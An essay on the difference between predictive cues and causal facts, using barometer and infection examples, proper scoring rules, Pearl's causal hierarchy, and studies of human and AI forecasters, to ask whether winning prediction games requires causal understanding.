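# Predictive Facts and Real Facts: Does Winning a Prediction Game Require Understanding Reality?

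## Cues, causes and what a prediction game scores

A fact can help to predict an outcome without helping to cause it. The standard example is a barometer reading. A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury in the barometer and soon afterwards produces a storm, so someone who watches the mercury can forecast storms rather well, even though the mercury has no effect on the weather. How well can a forecaster do using only such facts, and when does good forecasting require understanding what causes the outcome? These questions belong to epistemology, statistics and the philosophy of science, and in recent years they have come up again about neural networks that learn by prediction alone.

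The barometer came into philosophy as a counterexample to David Hume's definition of a cause as, roughly, a kind of event that is always followed by another kind. By that definition, if the mercury in a barometer always drops before a storm, the drop causes the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), which takes the example from Jeffrey's work of 1969, describes this regularity as "spurious". The word can mislead, because the regularity is real and only the causal reading of it is wrong.

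A *cue*, or predictive fact, is a fact that improves predictions of an outcome, whether or not it helps produce that outcome. A *causal fact*, or real fact, is a fact about what produces what, and knowing it lets someone work out how changing one thing would change the outcome. The correlation between a barometer's mercury level and storms is also a true fact about the world, so "real" is only a label here.

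The two kinds of fact overlap, since most causes are also cues. Low pressure, for example, both causes storms and predicts them well. But a cause can also be a cue that its effect is less likely. Suppose, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), that country people smoke far more than city people, and that city pollution causes more lung cancer than smoking does. Smokers in that population may then get less lung cancer than non-smokers. If so, a forecaster who learns only that someone smokes should lower their estimate of that person's risk, even though smoking raises the risk in both the country and the city. A cause can even fail to be a cue if it acts along two routes that cancel exactly. *Causal Models* allows for this case but treats it as exceptional, because in linear models the parameter values that produce an exact cancellation have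 measure zero.

A cue also works for a reason, even if the forecaster doesn't know what it is. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that when two events correlate and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, this does not appear to hold universally (certain pairs of quantum particles are an exception), but it holds well enough for barometers. The essay *Stuff That Makes Stuff Happen* applies similar reasoning to a person's beliefs, which can correlate with reality only if reality influences them, they influence reality, or some further factor influences both. So a person who forecasts from the mercury depends on the causal structure that connects the mercury to the weather. It remains open whether any of that structure has to be in the forecaster's head.

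### How the game keeps score

A prediction game scores forecasters only on how well their stated probabilities match the outcomes, not on their reasons. It needs a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The best-known rule is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a storm a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 on that forecast if the storm comes and 0.64 if it does not.

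Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard definition of a good rule. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probabilities they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement does worse. The strictness matters, because a rule that gave everyone the same score would be proper and useless. Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, a set of lecture slides, credits the meteorologist Brier with showing in 1950 that nobody can game the quadratic score. The proof takes two lines. Let the forecaster believe that a storm has probability p, and announce q. The expected score is

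p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the term (q − p)² depends on the announced probability q, and it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The forecaster therefore expects to score best by announcing p, the probability they actually believe. The remaining term, p(1 − p), comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty, and no announcement can reduce it.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules lack this property. The notebook page *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the absolute difference between forecast and outcome as an example. A forecaster who believes the probability of a storm is 0.8 can expect an absolute error of 0.32 by reporting 0.8, but only 0.20 by reporting 1. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by exaggerating, so their forecasts no longer reveal what they believe.

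A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe, and in the long run it favours those whose beliefs are closer to the true frequencies. But the score depends only on the stated probability and the outcome, not on how the forecaster arrived at that probability.

### Three forecasters and a barometer

In an invented example, low pressure occurs on 30% of days. A storm follows with probability 0.8 after low pressure and 0.1 otherwise. The barometer reads low with probability 0.95 when the pressure is low and 0.05 when it is not.

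Overall, storms come on 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% of days. A forecaster who knows only this base rate announces 0.31 every morning, while one who knows the pressure announces 0.8 when it is low and 0.1 when it is not. The barometer reads low on 32% of days, and the pressure really is low on 89% of those days, so the chance of a storm is about 0.723 after a low reading and about 0.115 otherwise.

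| Forecaster knows | Announces | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.31 always | 0.214 |
| Barometer reading | 0.723 or 0.115 | 0.133 |
| Air pressure | 0.8 or 0.1 | 0.111 |

Each score is the average of p(1 − p) over the days. The pressure forecaster's score, for example, is 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.111. Even that score is well above zero, because the pressure doesn't fully determine whether there will be a storm.

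The barometer reader gets 78% of the improvement over the base rate that full knowledge of the cause would give, using an instrument that doesn't affect the weather. All three forecasters are reliable, meaning that when they announce a probability, storms come about that often. They differ in resolution, which is how well they sort the days into stormier and calmer ones. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that proper scores in general can be broken down this way, and that both qualities are desirable for reasons independent of scores. The barometer reader's resolution is 0.080 and the pressure forecaster's is 0.103, and subtracting these from 0.214 gives the scores in the table, up to rounding. Sorting days well is a real achievement, but it doesn't require knowing what causes storms.

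The cause does have one advantage over the cue. Someone who already knows the pressure gains nothing by looking at the barometer, because the chance of a storm given low pressure is 0.8 whatever the barometer reads. Reichenbach called this *screening off* and used it in 1956 to separate causes from mere correlates. The reverse does not hold, since someone who has read the barometer can still gain from learning the pressure. Every proper scoring rule, including Brier's, will therefore rank the pressure forecaster at least as high as the barometer reader. This advantage depends on knowing the pressure exactly, and in practice people learn the pressure from a barometer. A cue can score higher than a cause if the forecaster can measure the cause only badly.

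Simple probabilities like these also can't show which way the influence runs, because raising a probability is a symmetrical relation, unlike causing. If a low reading makes a storm more likely, then a storm makes it more likely that the reading was low. Someone who slept all morning and woke to thunder could put the chance of a low reading at 0.75, compared with 0.13 on a day without a storm.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

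To represent the difference one needs a *causal model*: a diagram of which variables directly affect which, together with the probabilities or equations for each effect. The diagram for the barometer has one arrow from pressure to reading and one from pressure to storm, and no arrow between reading and storm. With L for low pressure, B for a low reading and S for a storm, the diagram lets one write the probability of any combination as a product with one factor per variable:

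P(L, B, S) = P(L) × P(B | L) × P(S | L).

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and cuts its link to its usual causes, while every other mechanism carries on as before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it as do(X). On the diagram, intervening means erasing the arrows that point into the variable, and in the formula it means deleting that variable's factor. Suppose somebody pushes the mercury down by hand. The factor P(B | L) drops out, and what remains gives

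P(S | do(B)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31,

which is the base rate. *Seeing* a low reading puts the chance of a storm at 0.723, and *making* a low reading leaves it at 0.31. A forecaster who didn't know about the tampering would carry on announcing 0.723, which is one of the ways in which cues break.

The same gap appears wherever two things share a common cause. Hazard (2021), in *Causal vs Predictive Models, and the Causal Taboo*, gives the simplified example of children who listen to Mozart and later get higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Wealthy families play more Mozart, and wealth raises scores. The music is a good cue for the score, but playing more of it would not change the score. Randomised trials are designed to avoid this problem. When a coin flip decides who takes a drug, the choice no longer depends on wealth, education or anything else that would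 normally influence it.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges questions on three levels. The first, *association*, covers how seeing X should change one's belief in Y, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. The second, *intervention*, covers what would happen to Y if one did X, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. The third, *counterfactuals*, covers whether Y would have happened without X, given that both happened, such as whether it was the aspirin that cured the headache.

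The answers can support opposite conclusions even when one mechanism generates them all. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant people show a certain symptom, and doctors usually prescribe a drug for it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. In this population, 74% of the people who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. If everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive; if no one were, 40% would. About 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with treatment. A forecaster should treat a prescription as a sign that the patient is more likely to survive, but a health official who prescribed the drug to everyone because of the observed survival rates would cause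 more deaths.

Pearl holds that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, and that no amount of passive observation makes up for its absence. He adds that a system that optimises some property of the observed data, however sophisticated the property, remains at the level of association. A cleverer scoring rule therefore cannot fix the problem in prediction games. Bareinboim and colleagues formalise the claim and prove that, for almost all causal models (in a precise measure-theoretic sense), data from one level do not settle questions at higher levels.

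### Opposite arrows, identical scores

The smallest case needs only two variables. With the numbers above, pressure and storms occur together as follows.

| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Other pressure | 0.07 | 0.63 |

One forecaster believes that low pressure causes storms. Pressure is low with probability 0.3, and a storm follows with probability 0.8 if it is low and 0.1 if it is not. Another believes that storms cause low pressure. A storm comes with probability 0.31, and pressure is low with probability 0.774 if there is a storm and 0.087 if there is not. Both accounts give the same probabilities for the four combinations of pressure and storm. Both forecasters will therefore announce a 0.8 chance of a storm whenever pressure is low and 0.1 whenever it is not, so any scoring rule must give them equal scores. But they disagree about what would happen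 if someone lowered the pressure artificially. The first expects storms 80% of the time, and the second expects them 31% of the time.

Suppose a third forecaster believes that falling mercury lowers the air pressure, and that the low pressure then brings the storm. Statisticians call diagrams *Markov equivalent* when they imply the same pattern of independence among the variables. This chain from mercury to pressure to storm is Markov equivalent to the true diagram, and so is the reverse chain from storm to pressure to mercury. The third forecaster therefore scores 0.111 when told the pressure and 0.133 when told only the reading, the same as a competent meteorologist, despite thinking that pushing down the mercury could bring on a storm. People know this is false because they, or someone they learned from, have intervened on a barometer, not because of the record of readings and storms.

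Passive data can carry some causal information. If two variables are independent but become dependent once a third is known, and no common cause has gone unrecorded, then the only diagram that fits has arrows running from both of them into the third. Pearl proved in 1988 that the probabilities determine the diagram uniquely if the order of events is known, every combination of values has some chance of occurring, no common cause is missing from the records, and the diagram is no more complicated than the data require. The condition about common causes is hard to meet. If a record of barometer readings and later storms leaves out air pressure, the resulting diagram will wrongly have an arrow from the barometer reading to the storm.

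Assumptions about the form of the relationships can also help identify causal direction. When effects are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve, the direction of an arrow between two variables can be inferred from their joint distribution. The same is true of most nonlinear relationships with additive noise. Without an assumption about form, the joint distribution of yes-or-no variables like those in the storm example can only narrow the possibilities to a set of equivalent diagrams. All of these results exclude one of the two models in advance, on grounds that come from outside the game, and two forecasters who announce the same numbers still receive the same score.

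Simplicity is another possible tie-breaker, and a more contentious one. The essay *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* uses invented data on rain, sprinklers, wet pavements and slippery pavements. A standard textbook algorithm, applied to the variables in an unlucky order, produces a diagram in which wet pavements cause rain. This diagram gives the same probabilities as the sensible one and differs only under intervention, where it implies that covering the pavement with a tarpaulin would make rain less likely. One commenter objected that the sensible diagram needs eight parameters and the absurd one nine, so there is a reason to prefer the sensible one before anybody intervenes. Another replied by keeping every number but renaming the variables camping, swimming, s'mores and being tired. With those names, the nine-parameter diagram looks right and the simpler one has tiredness causing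 camping. Defenders of simplicity answered that real data on camping would not have those numbers, and that more data usually favours the true structure. That may well be so when the rival diagrams differ in complexity, but simplicity can't decide between "pressure causes storms" and "storms cause pressure", because each takes three parameters.

With assumptions, passive records can also answer questions about actions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the field as the study of the consequences of interventions, which requires assumptions beyond those that suffice for association. The simplest method applies when a recorded variable Z is the only common cause of X and Y. It takes the probability of Y given X and Z and averages it over the values of Z, weighting each by how often it normally occurs. With pressure as Z, this gives a probability of 0.31 for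 a storm after someone tampers with the barometer, using records in which nobody ever tampered with it. Pearl points out that if the diagram has an arrow between every pair of variables, it has no testable implications, and the answer depends entirely on whether the diagram is right.

### What understanding will mean

Here, "understanding" means the ability to answer questions beyond the one the game scores, especially questions about what would happen if things were different. The philosopher James Woodward calls these what-if-things-had-been-different questions, and in his account, a good explanation enables people to answer them. People also use "understanding" for other things, including a feeling of clarity, which a person can have while being quite wrong.

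Papineau (1978) asks such questions about a barometer. Once the pressure had dropped, rain would have followed even if the mercury had stayed up, but not if the water vapour had failed to condense. The fall in the mercury and the condensation both come between the drop in pressure and the rain, and in the right circumstances both regularly accompany it. A person who understands rain can explain why it depends on the condensation and not on the mercury.

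On this definition, understanding comes in degrees, and even a correct causal model leaves some questions open. For example, we can't use it to determine whether a storm that followed low pressure would have come anyway. Storms follow low pressure with probability 0.8 and other pressure with probability 0.1. Storms that would have happened regardless account for at most 0.1 of that 0.8, so the probability that the low pressure was needed is between 0.875 and 1. The encyclopedia entry on causal models gives a legal example, in which a worker exposed to asbestos develops lung cancer and the probability that he would have escaped it without the exposure is between 0.45 and 1. Narrowing these ranges takes more than the causal diagram and its probabilities. It requires the equations behind the probabilities, including how the unrecorded factors vary from case to case.

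A review on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), expresses doubt that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct, and Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that others have questioned whether interventional or counterfactual statements are meaningful. The working definition requires only that some questions of the form "what if someone did this?" have right and wrong answers, even if the objections hold in other cases. Whether pushing down the mercury brings on a storm is surely one such question.

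The definition has a consequence that may look odd. Suppose one person can see only the barometer but knows that it merely registers the pressure, while the forecaster knows the pressure every morning but believes that the mercury controls it. Under this definition, the first person understands storms better but loses the prediction game by 0.133 to 0.111.

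## Why a cue can beat a cause

A cue can predict an outcome better than a cause does because the cue is easier to measure, or because the outcome leaves clearer traces than its causes do. A cue can also predict better when the true model has more parts than anyone can estimate from limited data.

### The facts that predict best

Suppose a forecaster has a correct causal diagram and can look up every variable in it except the one they want to predict. In 1988 Pearl worked out which variables they need, and called this set the *Markov blanket*. It consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once the forecaster knows their values, no other variable in the diagram can improve the forecast.

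The proof uses the diagram's product formula, in which each variable's factor is conditional on its direct causes. To find the probability of X given everything else, the forecaster compares the product when X is true with the product when X is false. Any factor that doesn't contain X is the same in both products and cancels. What remains is

P(X | everything else) ∝ P(X | causes of X) × the product, over each effect Y of X, of P(Y | causes of Y).

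The first factor contains the causes of X. The others contain its effects and whatever else causes those effects.

This formula doesn't favour causes over effects. The forecaster doesn't need to tell them apart, because Markov equivalent diagrams give every variable the same blanket. With enough data, an algorithm can find the blanket by keeping the variables that still improve the forecast once all the others are known. The list it returns will mix causes with effects.

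Tomorrow's storm has no effects yet, so a forecaster has to rely on its causes and on earlier cues, which would add no information if the forecaster knew all the causes exactly. But many predictions are about things that have already happened and that the forecaster hasn't seen, such as a patient becoming infected. The effects of these events are available, and they are often the best evidence.

### An infection and its test

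In another invented example, a fifth of the people in a town have been exposed to a virus. Exposed people become infected with probability 0.3 and unexposed people with probability 0.01, so 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 6.8% of the town is infected. An antibody test is positive for 95% of infected people (its sensitivity) and negative for 98% of uninfected people (its specificity).

One forecaster knows who was exposed, and announces a 0.3 chance of infection for those people and 0.01 for everyone else. Another knows only the test results. Out of 100,000 people, 8,324 test positive, and 6,460 of them are infected, so the chance of infection after a positive test is 6,460 / 8,324, or 0.776. The other 91,676 test negative, and 340 of them are infected, so the chance after a negative test is about 0.004.

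| Forecaster knows | Announces | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.068 always | 0.063 |
| Exposure | 0.3 or 0.01 | 0.050 |
| Test result | 0.776 or 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Exposure and test result | 0.953, 0.324, 0.021 or 0.001 | 0.011 |

Knowing the cause (exposure) removes about a fifth of the base-rate forecaster's expected error, and knowing the effect (the test result) removes almost three quarters. The effect is the better predictor because most exposed people escape infection, and the exposure record doesn't show who did. The test is done after a person has either been infected or escaped, so its result reflects everything that contributed to the infection, including chance events that nobody could have recorded.

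An effect must be a fairly clear trace of the outcome to beat a cause in this way. If the test had a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8, the forecaster using it would have an expected score of 0.058 and would lose to the forecaster who knew about exposure.

The table's last row shows why the blanket includes both. After a positive test, the chance of infection is 0.953 for someone who was exposed and 0.324 for someone who wasn't, so a doctor who ignored exposure would badly overestimate the second person's chance of infection.

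The other causes of an effect are the least intuitive members of the blanket. Suppose that all of the test's false positives come from a related virus, which 2% of people carry regardless of whether they have the infection, and which always turns the test positive. Carrying the related virus neither causes the infection nor results from it, and knowing who carries it doesn't help predict who is infected until the test result is also known. If the forecaster learns that a person who tested positive doesn't carry the related virus, the chance of infection rises from 0.776 to 1. If the person does carry it, the positive result is uninformative and the chance drops back to 0.068.

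This doesn't make the test a better guide to preventing infections. Preventing every exposure would reduce infections from 6.8% of the town to 1%, while changing every test result to negative would not reduce them at all.

### When leaving out a real cause helps

In these examples the forecasters know all the probabilities exactly. Real forecasters have to estimate them from a limited number of cases, and that gives false models another way to win. The statistician Galit Shmueli explains it with a small example in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011). Suppose that two causes determine an outcome, along with some noise:

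y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε.

One forecaster estimates both coefficients from the data. Another leaves out x₂, although it is a real cause, and estimates a single coefficient for x₁. The second model is false and its predictions are biased. But each estimated coefficient picks up some of the noise in the data, and the second model has only one.

The trade-off is easy to calculate. Let σ² be the variance of the noise, n the number of observations, and S the variation in x₂ that x₁ doesn't explain, added up over the observations. If both forecasters fit by least squares and then predict new outcomes at the same values of x₁ and x₂, their average squared errors, beyond the noise that nobody can predict, are

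true model: 2σ²/n
short model: σ²/n + β₂²S/n.

The short model therefore predicts better whenever β₂²S is smaller than σ². Suppose β₂ is 0.2, the unexplained variation in x₂ is 0.2 per observation, and the noise variance is 1.

| Observations | β₂²S | Extra error, true model | Extra error, short model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| 125 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

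Leaving out x₂ adds 0.008 to the average prediction error, regardless of the amount of data. Estimating its coefficient adds 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and this is larger than 0.008 when n is below 125. Dropping a real cause therefore helps most when its effect is weak, the data are noisy or scarce, or the other variables already contain most of its information.

With 50 observations, the false model's total error is 1.028 and the true model's is 1.040, a difference of only about 1%. The gap grows when there are many weak causes. If twenty causes like x₂ acted independently, estimating all of them from 50 observations would give a total error of 1.42, compared with 1.18 for a model that left them all out. Shmueli credits Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007) with the general result for any number of omitted variables.

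Shmueli's result is about the equation someone fits, which need not match what that person believes, so it doesn't show that false beliefs help people predict. A forecaster who knows that x₂ matters can still leave it out because there is too little data, or include it and shrink its estimated coefficient towards zero. But the result does mean that we can't infer from an equation's better predictions that its list of causes is more accurate. The short equation is also unreliable for predicting the effects of interventions if x₁ and x₂ are correlated, because its coefficient for x₁ includes some of the effect of x₂.

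Good prediction may still be evidence of a good explanation. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) describes a common argument that a model that predicts badly is more likely to have missed or misrepresented something about the process behind the data. Some researchers therefore recommend building the best purely predictive model as a benchmark for the explanatory one. This can be useful, but it can also mislead, as the infection example shows. The best predictive model there scores 0.011 and the model based on exposure scores 0.050, yet the exposure model is correct about what causes infections. The gap comes from chance and from the test, and closing it would require listing a symptom as a cause. The paper's full title restricts its claim to "causally consistent" models, so somebody has to rule out models that treat symptoms as causes, on causal grounds, before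 comparing predictions.

### Many models with nearly the same score

Another difficulty is that equations using different variables can predict an outcome almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Suppose a researcher wants to find the five variables out of thirty that best predict an outcome. There are 142,506 possible sets of five, and Breiman observed that many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. The researcher could draw a different conclusion from each of these equations about which variables matter.

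He found the same thing with neural networks. When he trained a network 100 times on a simple dataset, starting from different random weights each time, it reached 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on new data. He also noted that removing a random 2% or 3% of the data can change which equation ranks first.

Two forecasters who disagree about whether pressure causes storms or storms cause pressure have exactly equal scores, and more data of the same kind can't separate them. Breiman's equations, by contrast, have slightly different scores, so more data might eventually show which one predicts best. In practice, though, researchers often publish the equation they happened to find first and interpret its variables as the ones that matter.

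Breiman responded by averaging the predictions of many models, which usually predicts better than choosing one. He thought a more accurate model gives more reliable information about the process behind the data, even if its inner workings are hard to read. That seems right for questions such as which variables carry information about the outcome. But averaging doesn't help with the direction of causation, since an average of a thousand models would still rank the antibody test above exposure.

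### People with simple rules

Psychologists have found similar results with human judges. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared experts' predictions with those of formulas that add up a few measurements. He called a formula "improper" if its weights were not chosen to fit the data as well as possible. The simplest version puts all measurements on the same scale and weights them equally. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The fitted weights were checked against new cases.

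| What was predicted | Cases | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were psychotic or neurotic | 861 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, Illinois | 90 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students, Oregon | 111 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time. They also beat fitted weights in the two small samples but lost to them in the large one. This is what one would expect from Shmueli's calculation, but three comparisons are too few to establish a pattern.

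The measurements in these formulas were mostly cues. Ability and hard work contribute both to a student's high score on an entrance exam and to a professor's good opinion of the student years later, but the score doesn't cause the opinion. Another of Dawes's formulas predicts whether a marriage is happy by subtracting how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. Of 30 couples who described themselves as happily married, only two argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Arguments and sex are probably both causes and symptoms of how a marriage is going, and the formula works without separating causes from symptoms.

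Dawes still thought expertise was useful. Someone had to choose the measurements and know whether each one counted for or against the outcome, and he thought people were good at this but bad at combining the measurements consistently. The formulas therefore contain some human understanding, though not much.

The *recognition heuristic* relies on a single cue. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer applied it to choosing the larger of two cities. Someone who has heard of only one of the cities chooses that one. People hear more about large cities, so recognition can help predict a city's size without causing it. When students at the University of Chicago compared pairs of cities, their median score was 71% for American cities and 73% for German ones, even though they knew far more about the American cities.

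Simple arithmetic shows how ignorance could help. Suppose that when a person has heard of only one of two cities, that city is the larger one 80% of the time, and that people who have heard of both choose correctly 60% of the time. Someone who has heard of all 100 cities in a quiz will score 60%. Someone who has heard of 50 will recognise exactly one city in about half of the pairs, both in a quarter and neither in a quarter, and will expect to score

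0.505 × 0.8 + 0.2475 × 0.6 + 0.2475 × 0.5 = 67.6%.

The less knowledgeable person wins because not recognizing a name is a good cue, and the other person lost that cue by learning the names. This depends on recognition being more accurate than other knowledge, which is often not the case.

Later studies had mixed results. In 1999 Goldstein, Gigerenzer and two colleagues reported that shares in companies that ordinary people recognised had done well over six months. Michael Boyd repeated the test in a falling market and found in 2001 that widely recognised shares did worse than the market. In 2007 Patric Andersson and Tim Rakow tested more samples of shares and found no reliable advantage. For football, Thorsten Pachur and Guido Biele found in the same year that experts predicted the matches of the 2004 European Championship better than laypeople did, although the laypeople mostly chose the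 teams they recognised. Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2003 that people don't always follow the heuristic. When he asked students to compare a nearby town they knew to be small with a foreign-sounding city he had invented, they usually judged the invented city to be larger. They knew they had heard of the town for reasons unrelated to its size.

Thinking more can also make good cues less effective. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made 415,960 predictions about 724 professional sports games. Participants who also predicted details, such as the final score or how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting the winner than those who predicted only the winner.

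Kelly tested several explanations for why predicting details of a game made participants worse at choosing the winner. In some experiments, participants predicted something irrelevant to the result, such as the temperature, and in others they could earn a larger or smaller bonus. She concluded that tiredness, inattention and thinking too hard did not explain the effect. Instead, people who had predicted details of the game gave less weight to the teams' win-loss records and to home advantage. She argues that predicting hits or scores brings to mind facts that are relevant to the game but of little use for choosing the winner, and that people then take those facts into account.

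Those two neglected cues contain much of what anybody can predict about a game. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study, by Daniel Reeves and colleagues, in which prediction markets improved on simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films' box-office takings. The sports model used only home advantage and win-loss records. Reeves takes this as evidence that simple models are already close to the limit of what is predictable. Astral Codex Ten replies that adding win-loss records to home advantage reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points and the market reduced it by another 0.4, so everything else the bettors knew reduced the error half as much as knowing how good the teams were. It also points out that sports leagues try to make their games unpredictable, with salary caps and similar rules. Extra knowledge therefore has unusually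 little room to improve predictions in sport, and the results may not carry over to other subjects.

### Experts in tournaments

*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) summarises the psychologist Philip Tetlock's years of research into whether deep knowledge helps people predict politics. He recruited about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who made some 28,000 predictions about inflation, elections, wars and other matters. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple algorithms that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat all of the experts.

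Some experts did better than others, and the difference was related to how they thought. Tetlock divided them into *hedgehogs* and *foxes*, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs applied one big idea to many subjects, left out whatever seemed to be a distraction, and often described things as certain or impossible. Foxes used many ideas and sources and were much less confident. The foxes narrowly beat random guessing and sometimes the algorithms, while the hedgehogs lost to both.

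This is evidence against confidently applying one causal theory everywhere. It is weaker evidence against causal thinking in general, because foxes also use causal theories, and use more of them. Overconfidence alone could also explain much of the hedgehogs' poor performance. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gives a probability of 1 to an event that happens 80% of the time expects a score of 0.20, while one who gives 0.8 expects 0.16, even if both understand the event equally well.

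The economist John Cochrane defended the hedgehogs on different grounds. He argued that nobody can do well at unconditional forecasts, such as whether there will be a recession, and that a good theory is strong at conditional ones, such as how much a large stimulus would change national income. If he is right, Tetlock's tournament tested hedgehogs on the wrong questions. The economist Robin Hanson replied that a tournament could score conditional forecasts by counting only those whose conditions come true, although this takes many more questions. Gardner and Tetlock agreed that the idea deserved a test but doubted that it would succeed. They also expected a practical problem. Governments rarely adopt exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind, so a forecaster who was wrong can say that the condition was never met.

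Tetlock then led one of five teams in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. A small group of forecasters, called "superforecasters", consistently did better than the rest. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that, looking 300 days ahead, superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters could looking 60 days ahead. So forecasting skill is real and goes well beyond copying the base rate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that forecasters usually win by taking a base rate from historical data and adjusting it slightly for what is unusual about the present case, and usually lose by reasoning from first principles and big ideas.

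### The case for causal logic

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita disagrees, arguing in Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* that good prediction comes from using logic and evidence to work out how facts cause outcomes. In his view, experts fail because they collect facts without a method for drawing conclusions from them. He also thinks that because people adapt to what they expect others to do, predicting politics requires game theory, the mathematics of how people choose when the result depends on each other's choices.

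He interviews experts on a dispute about who wants to influence the decision, what outcome each of them favours, how much each cares about it, how flexible they are and how much power they have. He doesn't ask the experts what will happen. He puts their answers into a model of bargaining, which calculates how the participants' positions will shift and where they will end up. He reports that the CIA and academic specialists say such methods are right about 90% of the time.

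That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. If the status quo survived in 92% of disputes, a person who always predicted no change would be right more often. The best test, which Gardner and Tetlock ask for, would give simpler methods the same information. They note that Bueno de Mesquita's model might beat most of the experts who supply its data and still do no better than an average of those experts' forecasts, since averages often beat 80% or more of the individuals whose forecasts they combine.

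One of the comparisons he cites in his own support comes from a 2006 book on decision-making in the European Union, in which researchers tested a range of models on the same set of disputes. Christopher Achen found in his chapter that a simple weighted average of what the participants wanted was among the most accurate predictors, ahead of models that followed the legislative procedure in detail. This suggests that much of the predictive value may come from the experts' answers about who wants what, and that modelling each move may add less.

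Bueno de Mesquita also says he won a 2003 competition in which an American defence agency tested about six quantitative methods on questions about al-Qaeda's tactics and targets. He adds that other academics can test his software for free. Hanson objected that the other entrants in the competition were probably hedgehogs too, so his win didn't show that a causal model could beat a varied group of foxes. When Gardner and Tetlock called for a test against stronger competitors, Bueno de Mesquita offered to enter the tournament the intelligence agency was funding.

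His best-known example gives mixed support. In May 2010 he told an investment group that Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak's regime faced replacement within the coming year, especially by the Muslim Brotherhood. Mubarak fell in February 2011, and few others had predicted it. But the army took power first, and the Brotherhood's candidate did not become president until June 2012. A single prediction without a stated probability also can't show how often the method would raise a false alarm. Gardner and Tetlock similarly note that hedgehogs make more than their share of spectacular correct predictions, but also many false ones.

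So the evidence doesn't show whether causal models can beat good cues in open contests of this kind, because few causal models have competed on equal terms.

### How the AI forecasters work

In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, Hindustan Times reported. The Cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, with questions such as how much oil will cost or whether a state will restrict new data centres. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The report gives no details of how the bot makes its forecasts, so its win isn't evidence for or against the view that winning a prediction game requires understanding reality.

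More is known about its competitors. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that an AI forecaster is usually a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that leads it through a long process of research. The essay describes a test of one such system, made by the company FutureSearch, on whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it put the chance at 7%. It cited a biological mechanism (more than 200 viruses cause colds), a track record (fifty years of failed vaccines), and the problem that nobody measures colds well enough to confirm a decline. Poor measurement has no bearing on whether people will catch fewer colds, but it is a good reason to lower a forecast that somebody will have to score.

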